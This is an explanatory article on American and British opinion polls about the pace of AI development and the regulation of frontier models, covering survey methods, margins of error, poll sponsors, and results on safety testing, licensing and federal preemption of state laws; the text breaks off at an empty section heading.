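# American and British polling on slowing AI development and regulating frontier models

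## How are opinion polls about AI made, and who pays for them?

Since 2023, polling organisations in the United States and Britain have regularly asked the public how fast artificial intelligence should develop and what rules its makers should follow. Many of the questions concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies build at great cost. Majorities in both countries have usually favoured slower development, regulation by law and safety tests before release, though the size of the majorities changes with the wording of the question. People in both countries also tend to rank AI well below prices, jobs and health care as an issue. Campaigners and politicians still cite the polls, sometimes as evidence of whether the public accepts what AI developers are doing.

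To interpret these poll results, readers need some knowledge of how pollsters find respondents, how precise the results can be, and who chose the questions.

### Panels, weights and voters

Most AI polls survey one to two thousand people, nearly all of them online, through a standing pool of respondents called a panel. In a probability panel, the pollster recruits members at random from the population. AmeriSpeak, a well-known American example, belongs to NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. NORC and the Associated Press jointly run the AP-NORC polling centre, which uses AmeriSpeak for its surveys.

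According to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) for a July 2026 survey, NORC recruits its panel by drawing households at random from a list that covers about 97% of American homes, then contacting them by post, email, telephone or a visit. Of these households, 24.9% join the panel, and 29.7% of the panel members invited to the July survey completed it. Multiplying the two rates gives a cumulative response rate of only 7.4%, even though NORC selects households at random.

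Pollsters try to correct for differences between the sample and the population by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others until the two match. If graduates make up half of a sample but only 40% of adults, each graduate counts as 0.8 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.2. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 vote. Weighting works only to the extent that people who answer resemble people of the same age, education and so on who don't.

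People volunteer for an opt-in panel, often through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys. The pollster picks a sample from the volunteers and weights it to match the population. This is much cheaper than using a probability panel, and a large share of AI polling relies on it, including the many polls by YouGov. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, published in 2023, compared answers to the same questionnaire from three opt-in panels and three probability panels, 29,937 American adults in all, with 28 figures known from government data. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability panels by 2.6.

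Part of the gap came from people who click through surveys for the reward. In the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents answered "yes" to at least ten of sixteen unrelated yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% or 2% in the probability panels. In AI polls, this matters most when "yes" or "support" is the answer in favour of regulation, because careless respondents then add a few points to it, though they could not produce a 70% majority by themselves. But all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, a sign that they include too many politically engaged people.

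Opt-in firms object to being lumped together. Writing for YouGov in *Pew Research*, Rivers (2016) pointed to an earlier Pew test of nine opt-in samples in which YouGov outperformed its competitors. Dutwin (2025), who runs AmeriSpeak and so has an interest in the matter, granted that opt-in estimates are often close to national benchmarks but said the problem was with estimates for subgroups such as Hispanic adults and people under 30.

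A newer worry is that some survey responses are fraudulent. *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), which the pollster Gary Langer wrote for a professional conference in May 2026, describes recent cases. YouGov had to disown a study for the Bible Society, a British charity, after finding fraudulent respondents that its filters should have caught. The study had seemed to show young people returning to church. *Opt-in Online Research* also cites research that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of the responses from most of the panels it checked, and in 41% from one. Nobody has shown contamination on that scale in a published poll about AI policy, but the risk is greater in 2026 than it was when Pew ran its comparison in 2021.

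A poll also has to define whom it represents. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults about AI in May 2026. Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,001 registered voters in April, and Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) covers 1,004 members of the "Likely Electorate", people whom the pollster expects to vote. Identifying likely voters involves guesswork, because roughly a third of eligible Americans sit out even presidential elections and, as Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) explains, people are poor judges of whether they will vote. Polls of adults are better suited to measuring what the public thinks, since AI also affects people who never vote, while polls of voters are a better guide to the electoral risks politicians face. A trend line that combines polls of adults with polls of voters should carry a warning.

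### The margin of error

In September 2026 AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI. It put the margin of sampling error at plus or minus 2.9 percentage points, as Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The margin describes how far a result may stray by chance because the pollster interviewed some people and not everyone. For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, the formula is

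margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where *n* is the number of people interviewed and *p* the share who gave a certain answer. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: if a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. Pollsters normally publish the margin for *p* = 0.5, where it is widest. For the September poll that gives

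1.96 × √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 2,140 ) = 0.021, or 2.1 points.

The published margin is larger because the AP-NORC sample is not a simple random one. A simple random sample would need about 1,140 people (0.9604 / 0.029²) to have a margin of 2.9 points. Because of weighting and the panel's design, the poll's 2,140 interviews are only about as precise as 1,140 from a simple random sample. Survey researchers call the ratio between the two numbers the design effect, which here is about 1.9.

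Unequal weights cause much of this loss, since a few heavily weighted people can move the result. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where *w* is each person's weight. In the example with graduates, 1,000 interviews with weights of 0.8 and 1.2 come down to about 960. Weighting on six characteristics at once makes the weights more unequal and reduces the effective sample size further. The Argument's *How our surveys work* describes an extreme case from 2016, when one participant in a presidential tracking poll sometimes counted for 30 times as much as the average respondent, which by itself inflated Donald Trump's apparent support among Black voters.

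The formula gives larger margins for subgroups than for the full sample. In AP-NORC's July survey, the margin was 3.7 points overall, but 5.4 for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents. A change between two separate polls is also less certain than either result. If both have a margin of 2.9 points, the margin on the difference is √(2.9² + 2.9²), or 4.1, so a three-point rise from one poll to the next may be due to sampling error alone.

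Opt-in polls often report a margin of error too, though the formula assumes a random sample, which they don't have. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main US professional body for pollsters, long rejected the practice. In *Understanding a “credibility interval”* (2012), an AAPOR committee explained that such a margin depends on a statistical model linking the volunteers to the population, and that outsiders cannot easily check the model. In 2015 the association began accepting these margins on the condition that the pollster describes the model and its assumptions (AAPOR 2016). The margin of plus or minus 2.7 points on the CBS News poll, which YouGov conducted, is a model-based figure of this kind.

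These margins cover only errors due to chance. People who join panels may also differ from people who don't, and a question's wording may push respondents towards one answer. Election results allow a check on some of these other errors. G. Elliott Morris' *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compares 10,443 American election polls with the results and finds that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, where chance alone would give 5%. Morris concludes that the real uncertainty is roughly double the stated one. Dominitz and Manski (2024) want pollsters to publish a "total margin of error" that includes the other sources of error.

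In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, which would still be well above half if the margin of error were doubled to 5.8 points. That doubling comes from election polls, where the question is simply which candidate a person prefers and the result can be checked against the vote. There is no official count of how many people think AI is developing too fast, and no formula for calculating how much a different wording would have changed the result.

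### What a topline shows

Readers can find a poll's exact questions and overall results in a document called the topline. A good topline also includes the answer options, the dates, the number of people interviewed and the share who were unsure. The topline for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,320 adults, adds the design effect (1.67) and results by party, age and use of AI.

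Small choices about reporting and question order can affect a poll's results. In an earlier wave of the Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states, and 33% were not sure. A press release that left out the unsure respondents could have reported 78% for the federal government. The AI questions in the CBS News topline begin at number 29, so respondents may still have had earlier questions in mind when they answered them. For *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), AP-NORC shuffled the items in a list and reversed the answer options for half the sample, which keeps the order from favouring any one answer.

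### Who commissions the polls

News organisations and universities pay for many of the best-known American surveys. AP and NORC share the cost of theirs, CBS News hires YouGov, and Fox News has a Democratic and a Republican firm run its polls jointly. Outside organisations sometimes fund such surveys too, as USAFacts, a non-profit that publishes government statistics, did with *State of the Facts*. Research institutes also produce surveys. Pew runs its own panel, and in Britain the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute have surveyed attitudes to AI together.

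Governments commission polls too, sometimes about their own plans. The British government paid for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, for which Deltapoll interviewed people in nine countries in October 2023. Deltapoll asked, among other things, whether they would support a government-backed institute that tests powerful AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced such an institute on 26 October, and the poll results came out the next day.

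Much of the polling on slowdowns and bans comes from groups that campaign for stricter rules. The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group founded in 2023, has published many American polls. ControlAI, a London group that campaigns against developing superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks), has commissioned YouGov to poll in Britain. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, also polls on superintelligence and organised two of the public appeals described below. The other side includes groups with money from the industry, such as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by large technology companies.

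Whether a poll can be trusted depends on its sponsor as well as its pollster. The pollster is responsible for the sample, the weights and the arithmetic, while the sponsor usually decides what to ask about, has a large say in the phrasing, and chooses which results to put in the headline. One AI Policy Institute poll from 2024 used a forced choice, in which respondents must pick one of two opposed positions. The options were "taking a careful, controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The cautious option included a benefit that few would turn down. An industry sponsor could as easily have asked people to choose between "letting American companies compete" and "rules that hand the lead to China", using the same panel and with the same margin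 of error.

After polls are finished, campaigners choose which results to cite and how to describe them. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a round-up by the American consumer campaign Public Citizen, opens with the claim that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Most of the polls it lists are about regulation, pace and trust, and a person can want changes in all three without opposing the technology. The round-up also includes a poll by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in which about 79% wanted a human to make the final decision on any use of lethal force. A poll can be accurate even when its sponsor has an interest in the result, but that interest is a reason to read the questions closely.

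### The events behind the polls

Pollsters tend to ask about AI when it is in the news, and they often ask about proposals from the latest public appeal. These proposals have varied between appeals. A pause would temporarily halt the training of more powerful AI, a slowdown would let development continue more slowly, and a ban would prohibit all development.

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time.
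- 1–2 November 2023: the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 22 October 2025: the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.
- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed the same day.
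- 13 September 2026: President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

In July, before the September appeal, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to help develop the means to slow AI later if that became necessary. They were not asking anyone to slow down yet, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* pointed out. The industry did not unite behind Amodei. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (Huamani, 2026) listed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia among the opponents, while Altman stressed that "pacing" did not mean stopping.

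AP-NORC began its September interviews eleven days after Trump's remarks. Pew warns that polls taken just after a major event can pick up a shift in opinion that soon fades, so the September result needs to be compared with earlier and later polls.

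## How many Americans think AI is developing too fast?

In four national polls from 2026, between 63% and 71% of Americans said that AI was advancing or developing too fast, and at most 8% said it was too slow. Respondents could also answer that the pace was about right.

### The four polls

Pew Research Center (2026) ran the earliest and largest of the four polls, surveying 5,119 adults on 17–23 February through its probability-based American Trends Panel, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. When asked about the pace of AI, 63% said it is advancing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% chose "not sure". According to Pew's published questionnaire, "not sure" appeared on screen as a fourth answer, and interviewers read it aloud to telephone respondents.

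YouGov asked about pace twice in May for *The Economist*, with different wording each time. It draws the samples for this series from its opt-in panel, according to its note on a later poll (YouGov, 2026). On 9–11 May, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" Given three options, 71% said it was moving too fast, 27% at the right pace and 2% too slowly. The question had no "not sure" option, though many others in the same poll did.

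Three weeks later, from 29 May to 1 June, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 adult citizens "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" In this poll, 65% said "too quickly" and 12% chose "don't know", an option the earlier poll did not offer. Both polls had a margin of error of 3.5 points.

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone on 24–28 September, through the AmeriSpeak probability panel. Labow reports that 64% thought AI technology "in the U.S." was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a reprint of the Associated Press's own story, adds that 27% answered "about right". The three figures add up to 99%, so hardly anyone can have answered "not sure".

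| Poll (2026) | Panel | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | Probability | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | Opt-in | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not an option |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Opt-in | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Probability | 64% | 27% | 8% | About 1% at most |

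### Why the results differ

The "not sure" option probably accounts for much of the eight-point spread. When YouGov added "don't know" in its late-May poll, the share saying "too fast" was six points lower than three weeks earlier, and the share saying "about right" was five points lower. Without that option, people who would have chosen it seem to have split almost evenly between those two answers.

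The wording of the question changed between the two YouGov polls, which could explain part of the drop. YouGov (2026) calls the two questions only "similar". Chance could also explain part of the drop, since the margin of error on the difference between the polls is about 5 points.

Still, if Pew's 16% had split evenly in the same way between "too quickly" and "at about the right pace", its results would have been 71%, 27% and 2%, exactly YouGov's figures from early May. The match is partly luck, but it suggests that the type of panel made little difference here, even though opt-in samples are usually less accurate.

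YouGov interviewed only citizens, while Pew and AP-NORC interviewed adults regardless of citizenship. Non-citizens are too small a share of American adults to move the total by more than a point or two.

The effect of the preceding questions is harder to determine. Just before asking about pace, Pew asked whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, first for society and then for respondents themselves. That may have made them think of possible harms. In the early-May YouGov poll, the pace question was the first about AI and followed questions on the death penalty, guns, immigration and affirmative action. In late May, it followed a question about whether AI could think and reason better than humans, to which 43% answered "worse". Measuring the effect of question order requires randomizing the order within one survey, and none of these three surveys did that with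 the pace question.

AP-NORC's 64% is almost identical to Pew's 63%, but it is lower than one would expect from a poll in which almost nobody answered "not sure". Polls on the country's direction show how much this can matter. In July, AP-NORC (2026) found 72% saying the country was heading in the wrong direction, with "don't know" below half a percent. In two May polls by *The Economist* and YouGov, which offered "not sure", 9% or 10% chose that option, and 62% and then 65% said the country was on the wrong track. If opinion on AI was the same and the questions were equivalent, AP-NORC's figure for "too fast" should therefore have been higher than those of Pew and the late-May YouGov poll. It was about level with them, and seven points below YouGov's early-May result.

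### Republicans and Democrats

Republicans account for most of that shortfall. In September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) had found 77% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 69% of independents saying so in early May. In late May, the figures were 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents. The September result for Democrats was within the range of the spring polls, while the result for Republicans was at least 12 points lower.

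The difference between the two polls' Republican figures is larger than sampling error would normally produce. With a margin of error of about six points for Republicans in each poll, the margin on the difference would be about 8.5 points. The definition of a Republican can't explain the difference either. AP-NORC usually counts independents who lean Republican as Republicans, while YouGov reports independents separately. But in YouGov's late-May sample, Republicans made up 32% of respondents and Republican leaners only 6%. Even if none of those leaners had said "too quickly", the combined figure would have been about 56%.

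One possible explanation is that Republicans were following President Trump, who had dismissed calls for a slowdown earlier that month. Another is that AP-NORC asked about AI in the United States, which may have made some people think of competition with China. According to Fortune, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it was highly important for the government to compete with other countries on AI. The wording could also help explain why 8% in AP-NORC's poll said "too slow", compared with no more than 2% in the other polls. To test whether Trump changed Republicans' minds, a pollster would need to have asked them the same question before and after 13 September.

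In all three polls with results by party, a majority in both parties say AI is moving too fast. The gap between the parties was 5 points in late May, 9 in early May and 22 in September, so it is much less certain how partisan the issue has become.

### Women and men, young and old

Women are more likely than men to think AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 68% of women and 58% of men said so, while 14% of women and 23% of men thought the pace was about right. Similar shares of women (17%) and men (15%) were not sure. Women were also more pessimistic about AI's effects on society and on their own lives, a pattern Pew has found across its surveys.

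Polls differ on how views vary by age. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) found almost no difference, with between 61% and 65% of each age group answering "too quickly". In YouGov's early-May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. AP-NORC found the opposite, with more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older.

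Older people's uncertainty may explain part of the disagreement. Pew found that 21% of people aged 65 and over were unsure about AI's impact on society, compared with 8% of people under 30. If older people are equally unsure about pace, more of them will have to give an opinion when a poll has no "not sure" option, and many may choose "too fast". That would fit YouGov's early-May result but not AP-NORC's, since hardly anyone in that poll was unsure either. So far, there is no good basis for saying that either older or younger people are more worried about the pace of AI.

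Young adults use AI the most, but many worry about its effects. According to Pew, about two-thirds of Americans under 30 use chatbots, and 48% of that age group expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Among people aged 65 and over, 23% use chatbots and 35% expect a negative effect.

### Is the share growing?

None of the four polls repeated an earlier question on pace, so they cannot show a trend. Pew prints past results in its topline beside questions it has asked before, and there are none beside the pace question. YouGov changed its wording within three weeks. Public worry appears to rise and then fall between Pew's 63% in February, YouGov's 71% in May and AP-NORC's 64% in September, but much of that movement could come from differences between the questions.

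In August 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) reported that 72% preferred slowing AI development down and 8% preferred speeding it up, which leaves 20% who chose neither. The poll is early evidence that most Americans were already wary of rapid development less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But it measured what people wanted to happen, while the four polls from 2026 measured what they thought of the current pace. The similarity between 72% in 2023 and 71% in May 2026 therefore does not show that opinion stayed the same.

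The closest thing to a trend comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has regularly asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by the summer of 2023. It has barely changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Americans as a whole did not become less concerned as ChatGPT use spread. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share of adults using it rose from 18% to 44% over roughly the same period, though a change in the question makes that comparison approximate.

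Opinion of AI has worsened on some other questions. Pew found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, based on surveys with Bentley University, reports that more Americans than in past years think AI does more harm than good, and that fewer trust businesses to use it responsibly. The share who think AI is moving too fast has plausibly grown as well, though Pew's flat results on concern are a reason for doubt. Pew could find out fairly cheaply by asking the same panel its February question again.

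### Does "too fast" mean that someone should slow it down?

A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it. Some people may want schools, employers and the law to catch up. Others may see no way to stop it, or fear that China would take the lead. Ron Theusch, a truck driver the Associated Press interviewed, was worried that self-driving trucks would take his job but also said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." None of the four pace questions mentioned a government, a company or a law that might slow AI, or the downsides of a slowdown.

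Some Americans who think AI is developing too fast are not pessimistic about its future. In the early-May YouGov poll, 71% said AI was moving too fast but only 51% were pessimistic about its long-term impact on society, so at least 20% of respondents thought it was moving too fast without being pessimistic. In a late-May poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, while 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on earth will die, and 50% disagreed. Most of those who said AI was advancing too quickly must therefore have had other reasons.

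When Quinnipiac University (2026) polled Americans in March, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. The question measured surprise at AI's pace, not whether people thought it was too fast, so the 51% could include people who are pleased with AI's progress.

AP-NORC came closer to asking about action when it had people rate possible priorities for the government. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. About half said this of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control, workers and innovation, but Democrats put more weight on the environment,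 and Republicans on the economy and foreign competition.

Respondents could rate any number of these goals highly. If 80% rated human control highly and 50% rated innovation highly, at least 30% must have rated both highly. The result on human control is strong evidence that Americans of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control. But few people would call human control unimportant, and respondents did not have to accept slower AI development in return.

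When pollsters ask about slowing AI development, about as many people support it as say AI is developing "too fast". In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the issue, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. But the first proposal also included regulation and the second required proof of safety, so the results do not show how many people want a slowdown for its own sake.

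Americans who want the government to act on AI have little faith in the politicians who would have to do it. In AP-NORC's September poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. Asked which party they trusted to do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither.

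## What rules and safety tests do Americans want, and whom do they trust to set them?

About two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, and about one in ten want less. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* put the figures at 66% and 12%. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its result is close to those of university pollsters. Support for more regulation had grown by six points since December 2025, with 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents in favor. Most frequent users of AI (62%) and most people who said they loved the technology (57%) also wanted more regulation.

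The Annenberg Public Policy Center asks instead what people think of the amount of government regulation of AI so far. In June and July 2026, 68% answered "too little", 22% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". The "too little" share was 65% in the spring, but the three-point rise could be due to chance, even though Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times. Among Republicans, the share went from 53% to 58%. The spring figure for independents is unreliable. It is 72% in the press release, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), but 61% in the topline, based on only 162 people.

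Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a larger majority in March, when 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Another 13% said it was doing enough. Annenberg's spring survey, which had just ended, found a majority nine points smaller. Annenberg offered a middle answer, "about the right amount", which 26% chose, whereas Quinnipiac reported only "enough" and "not enough". Quinnipiac also used live telephone interviewers, while most of Annenberg's respondents answered online.

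None of these questions specifies a rule, so a person who wants labels on fake videos and a person who wants the government to approve every new frontier model can both answer "more regulation". Pollsters have to ask about particular measures to tell these two people apart.

### Safety tests before release

The AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, has asked some of the most detailed questions about frontier models. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, conducted on 10–11 June. One question described a bill in Congress that would require "companies building the most powerful AI systems" to test them for safety before release. Respondents also read that opponents thought the bill would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Seventy-one percent supported the bill, including 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans, while 13%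 opposed it and 16% were not sure.

Fewer respondents (59%) supported having government experts test the most advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. Support was higher among Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%). Distrust of government may explain part of the 12-point gap between the two questions, but the questions also differ in other ways.

Most voters want review to be mandatory. When the institute asked them to choose, 65% preferred requiring companies to submit their most advanced models for government review, and 22% preferred a voluntary system. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the same survey, reports that only 50% of voters under 35 chose mandatory review. Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, polled Republican voters in May. According to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans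 support mandatory AI testing* (2026), 71% wanted mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% no testing before release.

Policymakers in Washington are debating whether safety reviews should be voluntary or compulsory. President Trump announced in the autumn that several leading developers had agreed to safety principles, including independent audits. The agreements are voluntary and set no consequences for companies that break them, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 noted in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

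More Americans want outside experts to test AI than want the government or the companies to do it. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% said independent experts should test AI systems before release, 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should. People could choose more than one answer, so at least 20% chose both experts and the government. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google head Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology.

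Gallup asked about AI systems in general. On 18–19 June 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults specifically about the most powerful systems. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported independent review before deployment and 11% opposed it. It also reports that 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results.

Verasight's 89% and the AI Policy Institute's 71% are not directly comparable because Verasight's published results have no "not sure" category. Without the institute's unsure respondents, support for its testing bill rises to 85% (71 out of 84). The remaining difference is small, given that one proposal involves tests by the companies and the other review by outsiders.

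In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Because the question mentions slower development, it tests support for rules better than a question that mentions only the benefits of regulation. But "maintain" implies that the rules already exist, which makes the cautious answer easier to give, and Gallup did not say which rules it meant. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have given both answers.

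Gallup and its partner surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. The main findings in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) concern use, training and trust rather than safety rules. Trust was still low and had hardly changed. Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 80% of registered voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll wanted regulation to put protecting the public interest first, while 19% chose promoting innovation.

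Most Americans surveyed supported government testing of AI programs even after reading arguments against regulation. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, who read briefings and arguments that experts from both sides had checked. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, such as that caution would hurt innovation, while between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. After reading both, 79% supported making AI programs pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024.

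That is good evidence that the support survives counterarguments. But the proposal covered programs that make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, banking and health care. The tests would look for bias, legal violations and security flaws, not for a frontier model's ability to help build a weapon.

### Licences, a federal agency and liability

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before it can release a model. A testing requirement can be much weaker, since a company might only have to run the tests and report the results. Pollsters have asked about systems close to licensing without using the word. In a January 2025 AI Policy Institute poll that Public Citizen cites, 73% supported safety standards for advanced models together with mandatory approval by a government board, which would certify that companies had properly accounted for extreme risks.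 The institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports another poll, in which 80% chose a similar system over three alternatives ranging from pausing AI to letting companies develop it freely.

Both questions combined the board with safety standards, so they do not show how many people would support the board alone. Verasight asked about a more limited power and found 80% in favour of letting the federal government block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk". Under that rule, a company could release a model unless the government found a problem, whereas a licence would keep the model off the market until the government approved it.

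The best recent polling question on a federal agency concerns the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models under agreements with their developers. A future administration could close it. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 64% supported establishing the centre in law, 17% opposed it and 20% were not sure. Respondents were judging an office that can test models but cannot punish companies. In the institute's August 2023 poll, 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI. More recently, Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported that voters in battleground areas strongly favoured a new agency to monitor and regulate AI.

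There is much less polling on liability, meaning whether a developer should have to pay for harm its model causes. The AI Policy Institute's June survey had no direct question about it. The closest was a forced choice in which one option left AI systems unregulated and put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. 8% chose that option, while 78% preferred mandatory safeguards. But respondents could have rejected the first option because it ruled out regulation, not because they wanted companies to pay damages. A useful question would ask whether a developer should pay when it took reasonable precautions and a criminal misused its model anyway.

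Two narrower measures in the June survey had about as much support as safety tests. Legal protection for employees who report safety risks at AI companies had 69% support, and stronger cybersecurity requirements for advanced models had 70%. The highest figure was 86%, for a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. That is in line with AP-NORC's finding that about eight in ten consider human control highly important. However, the off-switch question asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement and gave no argument against it, which tends to produce high agreement.

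### Federal laws that would override state laws

Congress can preempt state laws, which means overriding them with a federal law on the same subject. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the provision by 99 votes to 1 that summer.

Voters also opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that opposes preemption, polled 763 2024 voters with YouGov. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% were against the ban and 18% in favour. Common Sense Media's *Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws* reported 59% opposition in a separate poll, with Republicans opposed by 50% to 31%. Common Sense campaigns for children's safety online, and some of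 its questions were slanted. For example, 81% agreed with the statement that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

In November 2025, Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to a military spending bill. Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* found that 57% of voters opposed the idea and 19% supported it. The question mentioned the military bill, so some people may have objected to the tactic more than to preemption itself. In December, Trump signed an executive order on the issue. AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* says that under the order, his administration would propose a uniform federal framework to replace state laws.

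These polls asked about blocking state laws without saying what would replace them. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey offered more choices. Half of respondents said states should be allowed to regulate AI "until Congress passes federal legislation", 20% said states should be allowed to set their own rules, 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, and 14% were not sure.

The institute calls preemption its "weakest-performing proposal", which is accurate if preemption means barring states from acting now. But the half of respondents who would let states regulate until Congress acts may be willing to let a federal law replace state laws later. Many of them would presumably want to know how strict the federal law was, and the question left that out.

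Supporters of preemption often propose the opposite order. Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (January 2026) asked Congress to override certain state laws temporarily while it developed a national framework. The signatories argued that differing state rules threatened national security and that companies needed a single, predictable standard. Opponents worry that the federal standard would be weak. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, said a later bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", because states could no longer set stricter rules than Congress.

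Public Citizen cites the Common Sense poll as showing that voters trust states over the federal government on AI by more than three to one. In Annenberg's spring survey, people preferred federal to state leadership by a similar margin. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a person may want one set of national rules and still have more confidence in state politicians than in Congress. Common Sense also found that 73% wanted both levels to regulate AI.

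### Which kinds of AI the questions cover

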